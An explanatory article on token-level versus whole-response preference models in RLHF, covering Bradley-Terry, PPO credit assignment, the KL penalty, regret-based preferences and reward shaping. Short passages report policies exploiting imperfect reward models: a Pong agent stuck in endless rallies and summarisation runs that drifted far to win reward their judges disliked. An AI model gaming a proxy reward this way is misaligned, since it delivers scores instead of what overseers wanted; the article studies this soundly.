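# Token-level and trajectory-level preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

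## Responses, tokens and the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Usually, a person reads two complete answers to the same question and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones people preferred.

A person gives one verdict on a whole answer, which may run to several hundred words. The model produces that answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training can only change the probability of a particular token at a particular point. The verdict does not show where one answer became better than the other. Some methods give the whole answer a single score. Others write the score as a sum over tokens, estimate how much each token raised the answer's expected score, or attach a separate preference probability to every token. These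 methods rest on different assumptions about what a verdict on a whole answer can reveal about its parts, and it is still unclear how much the extra detail makes training more stable or more accurate. They share a set of definitions, many of which are older than language models.

### How a model produces a response

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, each one a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end marker or reaches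 a length limit. The prompt together with the tokens generated so far is the prefix, and the finished sequence of generated tokens is the response.

Write π for the model's probabilities and u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the tokens of a response y. The probability of the whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(u₁ | x) × π(u₂ | x, u₁) × … × π(uₙ | x, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁)

Generating a response of n tokens takes n sequential steps, but a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all n tokens in a finished response, as Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. This makes per-token probabilities easy to obtain, unlike per-token judgements, which are scarce.

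People instead supply preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two responses and one judgement. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other recommends saying you were busy and adds that professors "have to deal with it". The label records that the first response is better. Most readers could identify the phrase that makes the second one worse, but the dataset has no field for recording it.

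### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning such labels into something a computer can optimise takes a preference model, a formula that links the quality of two responses to the probability that a judge picks one over the other. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, the judge prefers each with probability 0.5. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 0.731, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.881. The judge can still pick the lower-scoring response, but does so less often as the gap widens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths.

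Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 with food tasting in mind. As Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons*, taste and smell have no natural measuring scale and tasters tire, so it is easier to give them a few samples at a time. The original version gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability of choosing item 1 over item 2 to p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Setting p = eʳ gives the logistic form. Ernst Zermelo had reached the same formula in the late 1920s while rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*.

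In one of the 1952 examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. For the first judge, diet 1 won only one of its ten comparisons. The fitted strengths were 0.053 for diet 1 and 0.474 for each of the others, so the model predicts that this judge would pick either rival over diet 1 nine times in ten, a gap of about 2.2 points in the logistic form. The second judge liked diet 1 best. The model can mislead when judges disagree like this. Fitted to both judges' choices together, it gives strengths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, a mild ranking that describes neither judge.

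The Bradley-Terry model's main assumption is that one score per item is enough to determine every preference probability. Ten items form 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the model uses only nine free numbers. It does this by requiring the odds to multiply. If a judge favours y₁ over y₂ at 3 to 1 and y₂ over y₃ at 2 to 1, the odds for y₁ over y₃ must be 6 to 1. The exact shape of the curve that converts score differences into probabilities matters much less. Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic form by assuming that a judge perceives each score with a random error from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. Normally distributed errors lead to the older Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

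Giving each response a single score rules out some patterns of preference. Suppose three people each rank three responses consistently: the first ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂, the second y₂, y₃, y₁ and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two out of three prefer y₁ to y₂, two out of three prefer y₂ to y₃, and two out of three prefer y₃ to y₁. Zeng and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The problem could arise in practice because preference datasets for language models pool many people's labels. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted food data well, and when it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

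Fitting the model to data means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. For language models the scores come from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number R(x, y). Call the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. Each pair then contributes the loss

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

and training minimises the average over the dataset. This is the negative log-likelihood of the verdicts. When the network scores both responses equally the loss is 0.693. A two-point lead for the preferred response brings it down to 0.127, and a two-point lead for the wrong one sends it up to 2.127. Each training step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down, with a force equal to the probability that the network had given to the wrong verdict. Pairs that the network already gets comfortably right barely move it.

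The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) dealt with this by shifting the trained reward model so that answers written by its human labellers had an average score of zero. Zeng and colleagues state more generally that many reward functions fit the same preferences equally well, and that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the best fit unique. The ambiguity is worse at the level of tokens, where different assignments of reward can lead to identical preferences.

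### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning's standard description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. Text generation fits this description, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. The transition, meaning the rule that leads from one state to the next, appends the token to the prefix. It is deterministic because the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, whereas a robot's arm may slip when it carries out a command. The possible texts form a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given prefix. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so the language model π is a policy.

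R(x, y) is the score of a whole response, and r(s, u) is the token-level reward for adding token u to prefix s. When only a whole-response score is available, the usual arrangement, which Han and Hu set out, makes r zero at every step except the last, where the reward for adding the end marker is R(x, y). The return is the sum of the rewards along a response, and the return from a given step onwards counts only the rewards still to come. Some definitions, like the one in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), include a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Work on language models commonly sets that factor to 1, in which case a reward given only at the end makes the return the same from every token onwards.

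Three further quantities concern what follows a given point in the middle of a response. Each has a superscript π because it depends on the policy that will finish the text.

- The state value V^π(s) is the return expected from prefix s when π supplies all the remaining tokens.
- The action value Q^π(s, u) is the return expected from prefix s when the next token is u and π supplies the rest.
- The advantage A^π(s, u) = Q^π(s, u) − V^π(s) is how much better token u is than what π would have achieved from that prefix on average.

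If a correct final answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then V is the probability of ending up correct, as Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. The advantage of a token is how much it raises or lowers that probability. For example, if an algebra mistake lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.2, the mistake would have an advantage of −0.5, and a later line that corrected it would have a positive advantage.

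When the only reward comes at the end, Q^π(s, u) is the value of the new prefix, because adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix. The advantage of a token is therefore the value after it minus the value before it. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R(x, y) − V^π(x), which is the score of the finished response minus the score π was expected to get from the prompt alone. The advantages thus divide a whole response's surplus or shortfall among its tokens, but calculating them requires V^π at every prefix, which judges have not provided.

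### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Training rarely maximises the reward alone. A reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and a policy that wanders far enough will find odd responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before preference training, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is to stop the policy from drifting to places where the reward model is unreliable. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

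KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise becomes

average R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the constant β sets the price of departure. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The log-ratio in the penalty therefore splits exactly into one term per token, log [π(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)], and implementations can apply the penalty as each token is generated. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes the common practice of subtracting β times this term from the reward at every step. The objective thus combines a per-token penalty with a single reward for the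 whole response.

### A language with two tokens

A small example illustrates all of this and can be checked by hand. It has one prompt, the two-token vocabulary {a, b}, and responses that are always two tokens long, so there are four possible responses. The reference policy is uniform, so a and b each have probability ½ at every step, and β = 1.

| Response | Whole-response reward | Probability under the reference policy | Probability that a judge prefers aa to it |
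|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.25 | – |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 | σ(2) = 0.881 |
| ba | 1 | 0.25 | σ(1) = 0.731 |
| bb | 1 | 0.25 | σ(1) = 0.731 |

Raising all four rewards by 5 would leave the last column exactly as it is.

With the KL penalty, a policy that always produces aa scores lower than the reference policy. It earns the top reward of 2, but it gives probability 1 to a response that had probability 0.25 under the reference. Its divergence is log 4 = 1.386, or 0.693 per token, so its net score is 0.614. The reference policy earns an average reward of 1 and incurs no penalty, so its net score is 1. The best policy must lie between the two, favouring aa but still giving the other responses some probability.

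Under the reference policy, the prefix a leads to a reward of 2 or 0 with equal chance, so its value is 1. The prefix b and the bare prompt also have a value of 1, so the first token of aa has an advantage of 0 and the second an advantage of +1. If the policy instead always follows a with a, but still chooses the first token with equal chance, the value of the prefix a rises to 2 and that of the prompt to 1.5. The first token of aa then has an advantage of +0.5 and the second an advantage of 0. The response and its reward are unchanged, but the credit has moved from the second token to the first.

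Common training methods give every token in a response equal credit, which avoids the question of which tokens earned the reward. Manvi and colleagues give the example of a solution that contains a mistake but recovers and reaches the right answer. Training then reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. In the toy language, more comparisons of complete responses would not show which token earned the reward. A judge who compares all four responses any number of times can establish that aa is two points better than ab and one point better than ba. But token rewards of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 for aa are all consistent with those comparisons, as long as the token rewards for ab still add up to 0.

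## The classical pipeline with one reward per response

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers, mostly at OpenAI, developed the training procedure that later methods build on or try to simplify. They began with simulated robots and video games, where a network learned a separate reward for every step. When they moved on to text, they instead scored each finished response once.

### Rewards for each step of a clip

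In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as a good backflip. A contractor watched two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The contractor could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", and the researchers then discarded the pair.

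A neural network assigned a reward r(o, a) to each step, where o is what the agent observed and a is what it did. Adding up these rewards gave the score of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry model turned two scores into a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(Σ r(o¹, a¹)) / [exp(Σ r(o¹, a¹)) + exp(Σ r(o², a²))]

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. A robot clip contained 15 to 60 steps, so one choice between clips was used to estimate dozens of rewards. The sum leaves out whatever would have happened after the clip ended, which a rival account of preferences, based on regret, includes.

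A single comparison cannot show which of a clip's 60 steps deserve credit, but thousands of overlapping comparisons partly can, because the clips started in different situations and the same network scored every step. If stumbles appear in many losing clips, alongside varied other movements, the best fit gives stumbling a low reward. Complete responses to a single prompt reveal less about which tokens deserve credit. They all start in the same place and run to the end, so credit can move between tokens without changing any response's total, as in the two-token language. A network that scores responses to many prompts may still learn some regularities.

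The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and blacked out the score display in the games. People made 700 comparisons per robotics task and 5,500 per game, spending three to five seconds on each. As baselines, the researchers also trained agents on synthetic judgements, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

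With 700 labels, the robots performed nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward, but their training tended to be less stable and to vary more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network gave positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. If so, its per-step "rewards" partly resembled values, because they contained some information about the future. The games were harder. Agents trained on synthetic labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward on Pong, but not on Breakout. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the gap between human and synthetic labels is only a rough estimate.

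In one variation, the researchers replaced clips with single frames, and the robots learned much less from the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so comparing them saves a judge's time but gives less detail about each step. In another variation, the reward network learned only from synthetic judgments gathered at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward network had captured only part of the goal, and the agent had moved into situations that the early comparisons did not cover.

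### One score for a finished text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the approach to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. Labellers saw four continuations of the same text and chose the best. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output one number, R(x, y), for the whole continuation y of text x. The probability of choosing continuation y_b was exp R(x, y_b) divided by the sum of exp R(x, y) over all four, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model for two options.

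| | Robots and games, 2017 | Text, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Clips of one to two seconds | Complete responses to one prompt |
| What the network outputs | A reward r(o, a) for every step | One score R(x, y) |
| Probability of preferring item 1 to item 2 | σ(Σ r(o¹, a¹) − Σ r(o², a²)) | σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) |

Training a model to write continuations only 24 tokens long took just 5,000 comparisons. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarisation took 60,000 labels and produced models that Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

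This work also introduced the KL penalty to the pipeline, a restraint that the Pong agent had lacked.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation with larger models. They had labellers compare two summaries at a time instead of four, and supervised them more closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Unlike the 2017 reward model, theirs gave rewards only for entire summaries and none at intermediate steps, as they note in a footnote.

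*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, with nine responses yielding 36 pairs. Shuffling those pairs into one large dataset caused the reward model to overfit, so the researchers processed all the pairs from a prompt together. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

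### How PPO turns one score into token updates

All three language projects trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm and tested it on robots and games. In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of responses, typically several hundred, and the reward model scores each finished response. PPO then needs a number for every token that indicates whether to make that token more or less likely.

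In the classical pipeline, the score for a response is the reward model's output at the end marker, the response's last token. The model also produces an output at every earlier token, but these aren't meaningful scores because the training loss ignores them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation pipeline from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and examined a reward model's output at each token. For one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token, stayed negative for most of the text, and reached 0.65 at the end marker. Getting usable scores for unfinished responses takes a different kind of training.

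Every token also carries its own share of the KL penalty, so the reward for token u at prefix s is

r(s, u) = −β log [π(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)], plus R(x, y) if u is the last token

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers "Probably Canberra." The answer has four tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker. Let β be 0.1 and the reward model's score be 2. These values and the other numbers in the example are invented.

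| Token | Log-ratio to the reference policy | KL term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | −0.7 | +0.07 | – | +0.07 |
| Canberra | +0.7 | −0.07 | – | −0.07 |
| . | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| End marker | +0.4 | −0.04 | 2 | +1.96 |

"Probably" gets a small bonus because the policy is now less likely than the reference to produce it. Almost all the reward comes at the end marker, although the answer was settled two tokens earlier.

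A value network, the learned estimate of V, has to bridge that gap. It predicts the return from every prefix, with future KL terms included, and learns by reducing the squared error between its predictions and estimates of the return based on the actual rewards. Comparing successive predictions gives each token a surprise:

δ = reward for the token + predicted return after it − predicted return before it

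If the predictions are exact, δ is the token's advantage. They never are, so PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds the surprises of later tokens with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The formula omits the discount factor because the language projects set it to 1. At λ = 0 the advantage is just the token's own temporal-difference error. At λ = 1 the predictions in between cancel, leaving the actual return from that token onwards minus the return predicted before it. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. Suppose the value network predicts 1.0 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after "Probably", 1.8 after "Canberra" and 1.9 after the full stop.

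| Token | Prediction before it | δ (λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 1.0 | −0.33 | +0.89 | +0.96 |
| Canberra | 0.6 | +1.13 | +1.28 | +1.29 |
| . | 1.8 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| End marker | 1.9 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The value network correctly identifies "Canberra" as the decisive token and "Probably" as a small step backwards. But at λ = 0.95, "Probably" gets a positive advantage because this response later named the right city. Other responses that open with "Probably" will name Sydney. If the value network is accurate, the later surprises average out to zero over many responses, and the average advantage of "Probably" approaches −0.33. A lower λ would bring the average close to that value with fewer samples, but it would also carry over any error in the network's predictions.

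PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the probability when the policy generated the batch. The objective stops improving once this ratio passes 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. If "Canberra" had a positive advantage and a probability of 0.5, raising its probability above 0.6 in that round would not improve the objective further. This clipping limits the change within a round, while the KL penalty limits the distance from the reference policy throughout training. On seven robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

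### A reward for responses, optimised on tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that this pipeline treats the same problem in two ways. The reward model treats it as a bandit, a decision problem with only one move, in which the whole response to a prompt is the action and receives one score. PPO treats each token as a separate move, with its own value estimate and update. The InstructGPT paper uses both descriptions in a single paragraph, which describes a "bandit environment" and then a KL penalty at each token.

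Both views have the same objective. In the "Canberra" example, the rewards add up to the score of the response minus its total KL penalty, which is exactly what the version that treats the whole response as one action would maximise. An ideal optimiser would end up with the same policy either way. The views differ in practice because the value network has to estimate the value of each prefix from final scores, and any error directly affects the token updates.

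### Evidence on instability

Rafailov and colleagues say this style of training is known to be unstable, citing a 2020 paper by Engstrom and colleagues. Huang and colleagues cite the same paper to show that small implementation choices can strongly affect stability. One of their own examples is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout is left on, token probabilities can't be reproduced, which corrupts both the KL terms and PPO's ratios. Problems like this would arise wherever the reward was placed.

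Error in the value network has the clearest theoretical link to the mismatch. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues shows that setting λ below 1 biases the updates only when the value function is inaccurate, and that more data cannot remove this bias. The updates depend more on the value network as responses get longer. At λ = 0.95, a prediction error at the end of a 48-token summary counts toward the first token's advantage at 9% of its size. Over 300 tokens the figure is about two ten-millionths, so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the value network's predictions.

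The value network is usually initialised as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's outputs before the end marker are meaningless negative numbers, but they report, citing earlier work, that starting from this copy can greatly improve the first updates.

There is less direct evidence from language models. Stiennon and colleagues found that a separate value network clearly outperformed one that shared its parameters with the policy. They separated the two because value updates could damage the policy early in training. That problem comes from sharing parameters, so it is weak evidence about credit for tokens. The InstructGPT researchers chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training at 175 billion was less stable, which made the larger model a poor starting point for the value network. But that instability arose while the reward model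 was learning to score whole responses, before PPO began. Neither result measures how accurate the value network's predictions were at individual tokens. Some later methods drop the value network.

The case for noisy gradients rests on a general result that Schulman and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper. The variance of the update grows with the number of steps, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the others. This should matter more for InstructGPT, which allowed responses of up to 1,000 tokens, than for 24-token continuations. Yet even with 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues saw runs that differed only in their random seed end up at quite different distances from the reference policy. This is consistent with noisy gradients but doesn't establish that they were the cause. The 2017 experiments also give some reason to doubt this explanation, since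 training on learned rewards was less stable there too, even though those rewards came at every step.

Some runs also look unstable because the reward model is inaccurate. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two runs with 1-billion-parameter models drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned higher total reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. PPO had succeeded in raising the reward, but the reward model overrated their summaries, and better credit assignment to individual tokens would not have corrected that error.

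Length effects are well documented but only weakly connected to the mismatch. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries than people did. After adjusting for length, judges preferred the models' summaries to human ones about five percentage points less often, which left the largest model at roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over its counterpart trained only by imitation. The most likely source is the labellers, who tended to favour longer summaries within the 48-token limit. A reward model that had learned this preference would pass it on wherever the score was placed. If anything, the KL penalty discourages length, because each extra token increases the penalty on average.

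Reading the score at the end marker creates one length effect. A response that hits the length limit has no end marker and so no valid score, and Huang and colleagues give it a fixed −1 to encourage shorter answers. This is a penalty only if a complete response would score above −1. In one of their examples, a complete summary from the model before PPO training scored −3.4, so a response cut off at the limit would have scored higher.

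## Preferences as judgements of regret

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. This score can rank clips differently from people. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car scraping a wall as it swerves clear of a worse accident. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. Their preference model scores a clip by its regret, the future reward that the agent gave up by departing from the best available choices. The regret model makes the same predictions as partial return for complete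 responses to one prompt, but not for parts of responses.

### Two ways to score a segment

Regret compares an agent with an ideal policy. Write V*, Q* and A* for the state value, action value and advantage when the best possible policy supplies the remaining steps. The optimal advantage A* is zero for a best action and negative for any other, because nothing beats the best policy. Reversing its sign gives the regret of one step, and adding up the steps gives the regret of a segment, meaning any stretch of consecutive steps:

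regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, u)] = −Σ A*(s, u)

In a sequel, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, write both preference models in one form:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2)

If g is the reward r, this is the partial return model. If g is the optimal advantage A*, it is the regret model.

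When every action has only one possible outcome, the values in the middle of the segment cancel and the regret simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [Σ r + V*(end)]

Regret therefore depends on the partial return and on how promising the situation is at the start and at the end. The speeding car starts out safe and ends about to crash, so its regret is large even before the crash.

The same paper gives a second example, in which an agent moves across a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that a judge will pick either one with probability 0.5. Each step away from the goal adds 2 to the regret, 1 for the step itself and 1 for the extra distance. The regret is 4 for the segment that moves away and 0 for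 the one that moves towards the goal, so the regret model predicts that a judge will pick the segment that moves towards the goal with probability σ(4) = 0.982.

The two models also treat luck differently. Partial return is higher for a segment in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket than for one in which they buy a losing ticket. Regret is the same for both, because the decision was the same. Luck plays no part within a response, since appending a token has only one outcome, but it matters in a conversation, where the user's next message is unpredictable.

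### How well each model predicts people's choices

To compare the models on real judgements, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins added a point, and roadblocks subtracted one. The subjects learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences remained.

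The average loss per judgement was 0.69 for guessing at random, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice a person made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, so something besides the rewards inside the segment was affecting their choices.

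The researchers then learned reward functions from the human judgements and computed the best policy for each. With large training sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, and with small ones the regret model did so more often. If anything, the data favored the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than random driving.

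All of this evidence comes from one small game whose rewards the subjects had been taught. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. The researchers deliberately made the best moves hard to work out, so the model did reasonably well even where that assumption was doubtful. The assumption is much more doubtful when people have to judge whether a half-finished proof is on course.

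### Why complete responses cannot tell the models apart

If two segments start in the same state, they share V*(start), which cancels in the difference between their regrets. If both end in terminal states, V*(end) is zero for both because no more reward can follow. When both conditions hold and transitions are deterministic, only the two sums of rewards remain, so regret gives the same preference probability as partial return.

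Knox and colleagues mention this as a special case, but it is the usual case for language models. Two complete responses to a prompt start from the same prefix and finish with an end marker, and each token leads to exactly one new prefix. We therefore cannot tell from whole-response data whether the judge compared partial return or regret. The conditions fail for unfinished responses and for replies in a conversation that will continue. For example, a reply that asks a clarifying question may offer little by itself but lead to a much better answer on the next turn.

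The two-token language shows the difference. Its complete responses have rewards of 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. Here are two ways to divide those rewards among the tokens, along with the optimal advantages.

| Token | Reward in table A | Reward in table B | Optimal advantage under either table |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b first | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a after a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
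| b after a | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| a or b after b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Table A gives reward only at the end, while Table B gives reward for the first token immediately and subtracts it again if b follows a. Each complete response has the same total reward in both tables, so they predict the same choices between complete responses under either preference model.

If the judge sees only the first token of each response, partial return compares 0 with 0 under table A and predicts that the judge will pick a with probability 0.5. Under table B, it compares 2 with 1 and predicts 0.731. Regret predicts 0.731 under both tables, because opening with b always gives up one point compared with the best response.

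### Reward shaping and what whole responses reveal

The reason lies in potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced while studying how a designer can change a reward function without changing the best policy. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. Each step then receives the potential after it minus the potential before it as an extra reward:

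r′(s, u) = r(s, u) + Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

When the extra rewards are added up over a sequence of steps, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, the total rewards of all responses to one prompt shift by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that the only other change that is safe in every environment is rescaling all rewards by a positive constant. Table B is table A with a potential of 2 on the prefix a, 1 on the prefix b, and 0 everywhere else.

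In text generation, two reward tables that give every complete response the same total differ only by potential shaping. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so the potential Φ can be the difference between the two tables' running totals at that prefix. Whole-response judgements therefore leave one number undetermined for every unfinished prefix. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that even unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine a reward function only up to potential shaping. Comparisons of fragments, scored by partial return, remove that freedom.

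The last column of the table is the same for both reward tables because shaping lowers both V*(s) and Q*(s, u) by Φ(s), so their difference doesn't change. Although whole-response judgements cannot determine a token's reward, enough of them therefore determine its optimal advantage. In the toy language, enough comparisons of all four responses determine every entry in that column.

The advantage of a token is much harder to estimate in real models, because it depends on the best way to complete the text after it. A dataset contains almost none of the possible completions. A network has to estimate the value of the missing ones by generalising from other responses, and the theory does not guarantee that these estimates will be accurate.

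### Learning advantages and using them as rewards

Knox and colleagues also asked what a learner could recover from unlimited judgements of every pair of segments of a fixed length. They call a preference model identifiable if a learner can always use judgements that follow it to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the original. The regret model is identifiable because segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more. Those segments therefore rank highest, and the learner can use them to identify the optimal actions in each state.

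Partial return can fail in three ways, one of which occurs when judges never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal chance, and declining it pays 0. A judge who compares outcomes ranks winning first, declining second and losing third. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking, so the ranking alone cannot show whether to gamble. Occasional errors help because their frequency shows how far apart the rewards are.

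Another failure affects tasks whose episodes can vary in length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes two segments of equal length equally, so the predicted preferences do not change. But in the grid example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 would make the agent avoid the goal forever. Single-step segments also provide no information about the discount factor.

The problem with constants does not usually arise for complete responses, because they tend to differ in length. Adding a positive constant to the reward for each token would favour the longer response and change the predictions.

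The 2024 paper examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers assume partial return. Both models use the same formula, so training fits g to the optimal advantage, which the developers then use as a reward for reinforcement learning. If the fit is perfect, this mistake only wastes computation. Optimal advantages are the original rewards shaped with Φ = V*, so the best policy is unchanged, and an agent can find it by picking the action with the highest g at each step. Knox and colleagues suggest that this could explain why methods built on partial return work well despite fitting people's choices poorly.

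In practice, the fitted g contains errors, and judgements of equal-length segments don't determine its overall level. If any loop in a grid has a positive total, an agent that treats g as a reward can circle it forever and never finish. When all loop totals are negative, the agent will head for an ending even if the real task rewards carrying on. Over 1,080 training runs, the sign of the highest loop total predicted well whether using g as a reward would do better than picking the action with the highest g.

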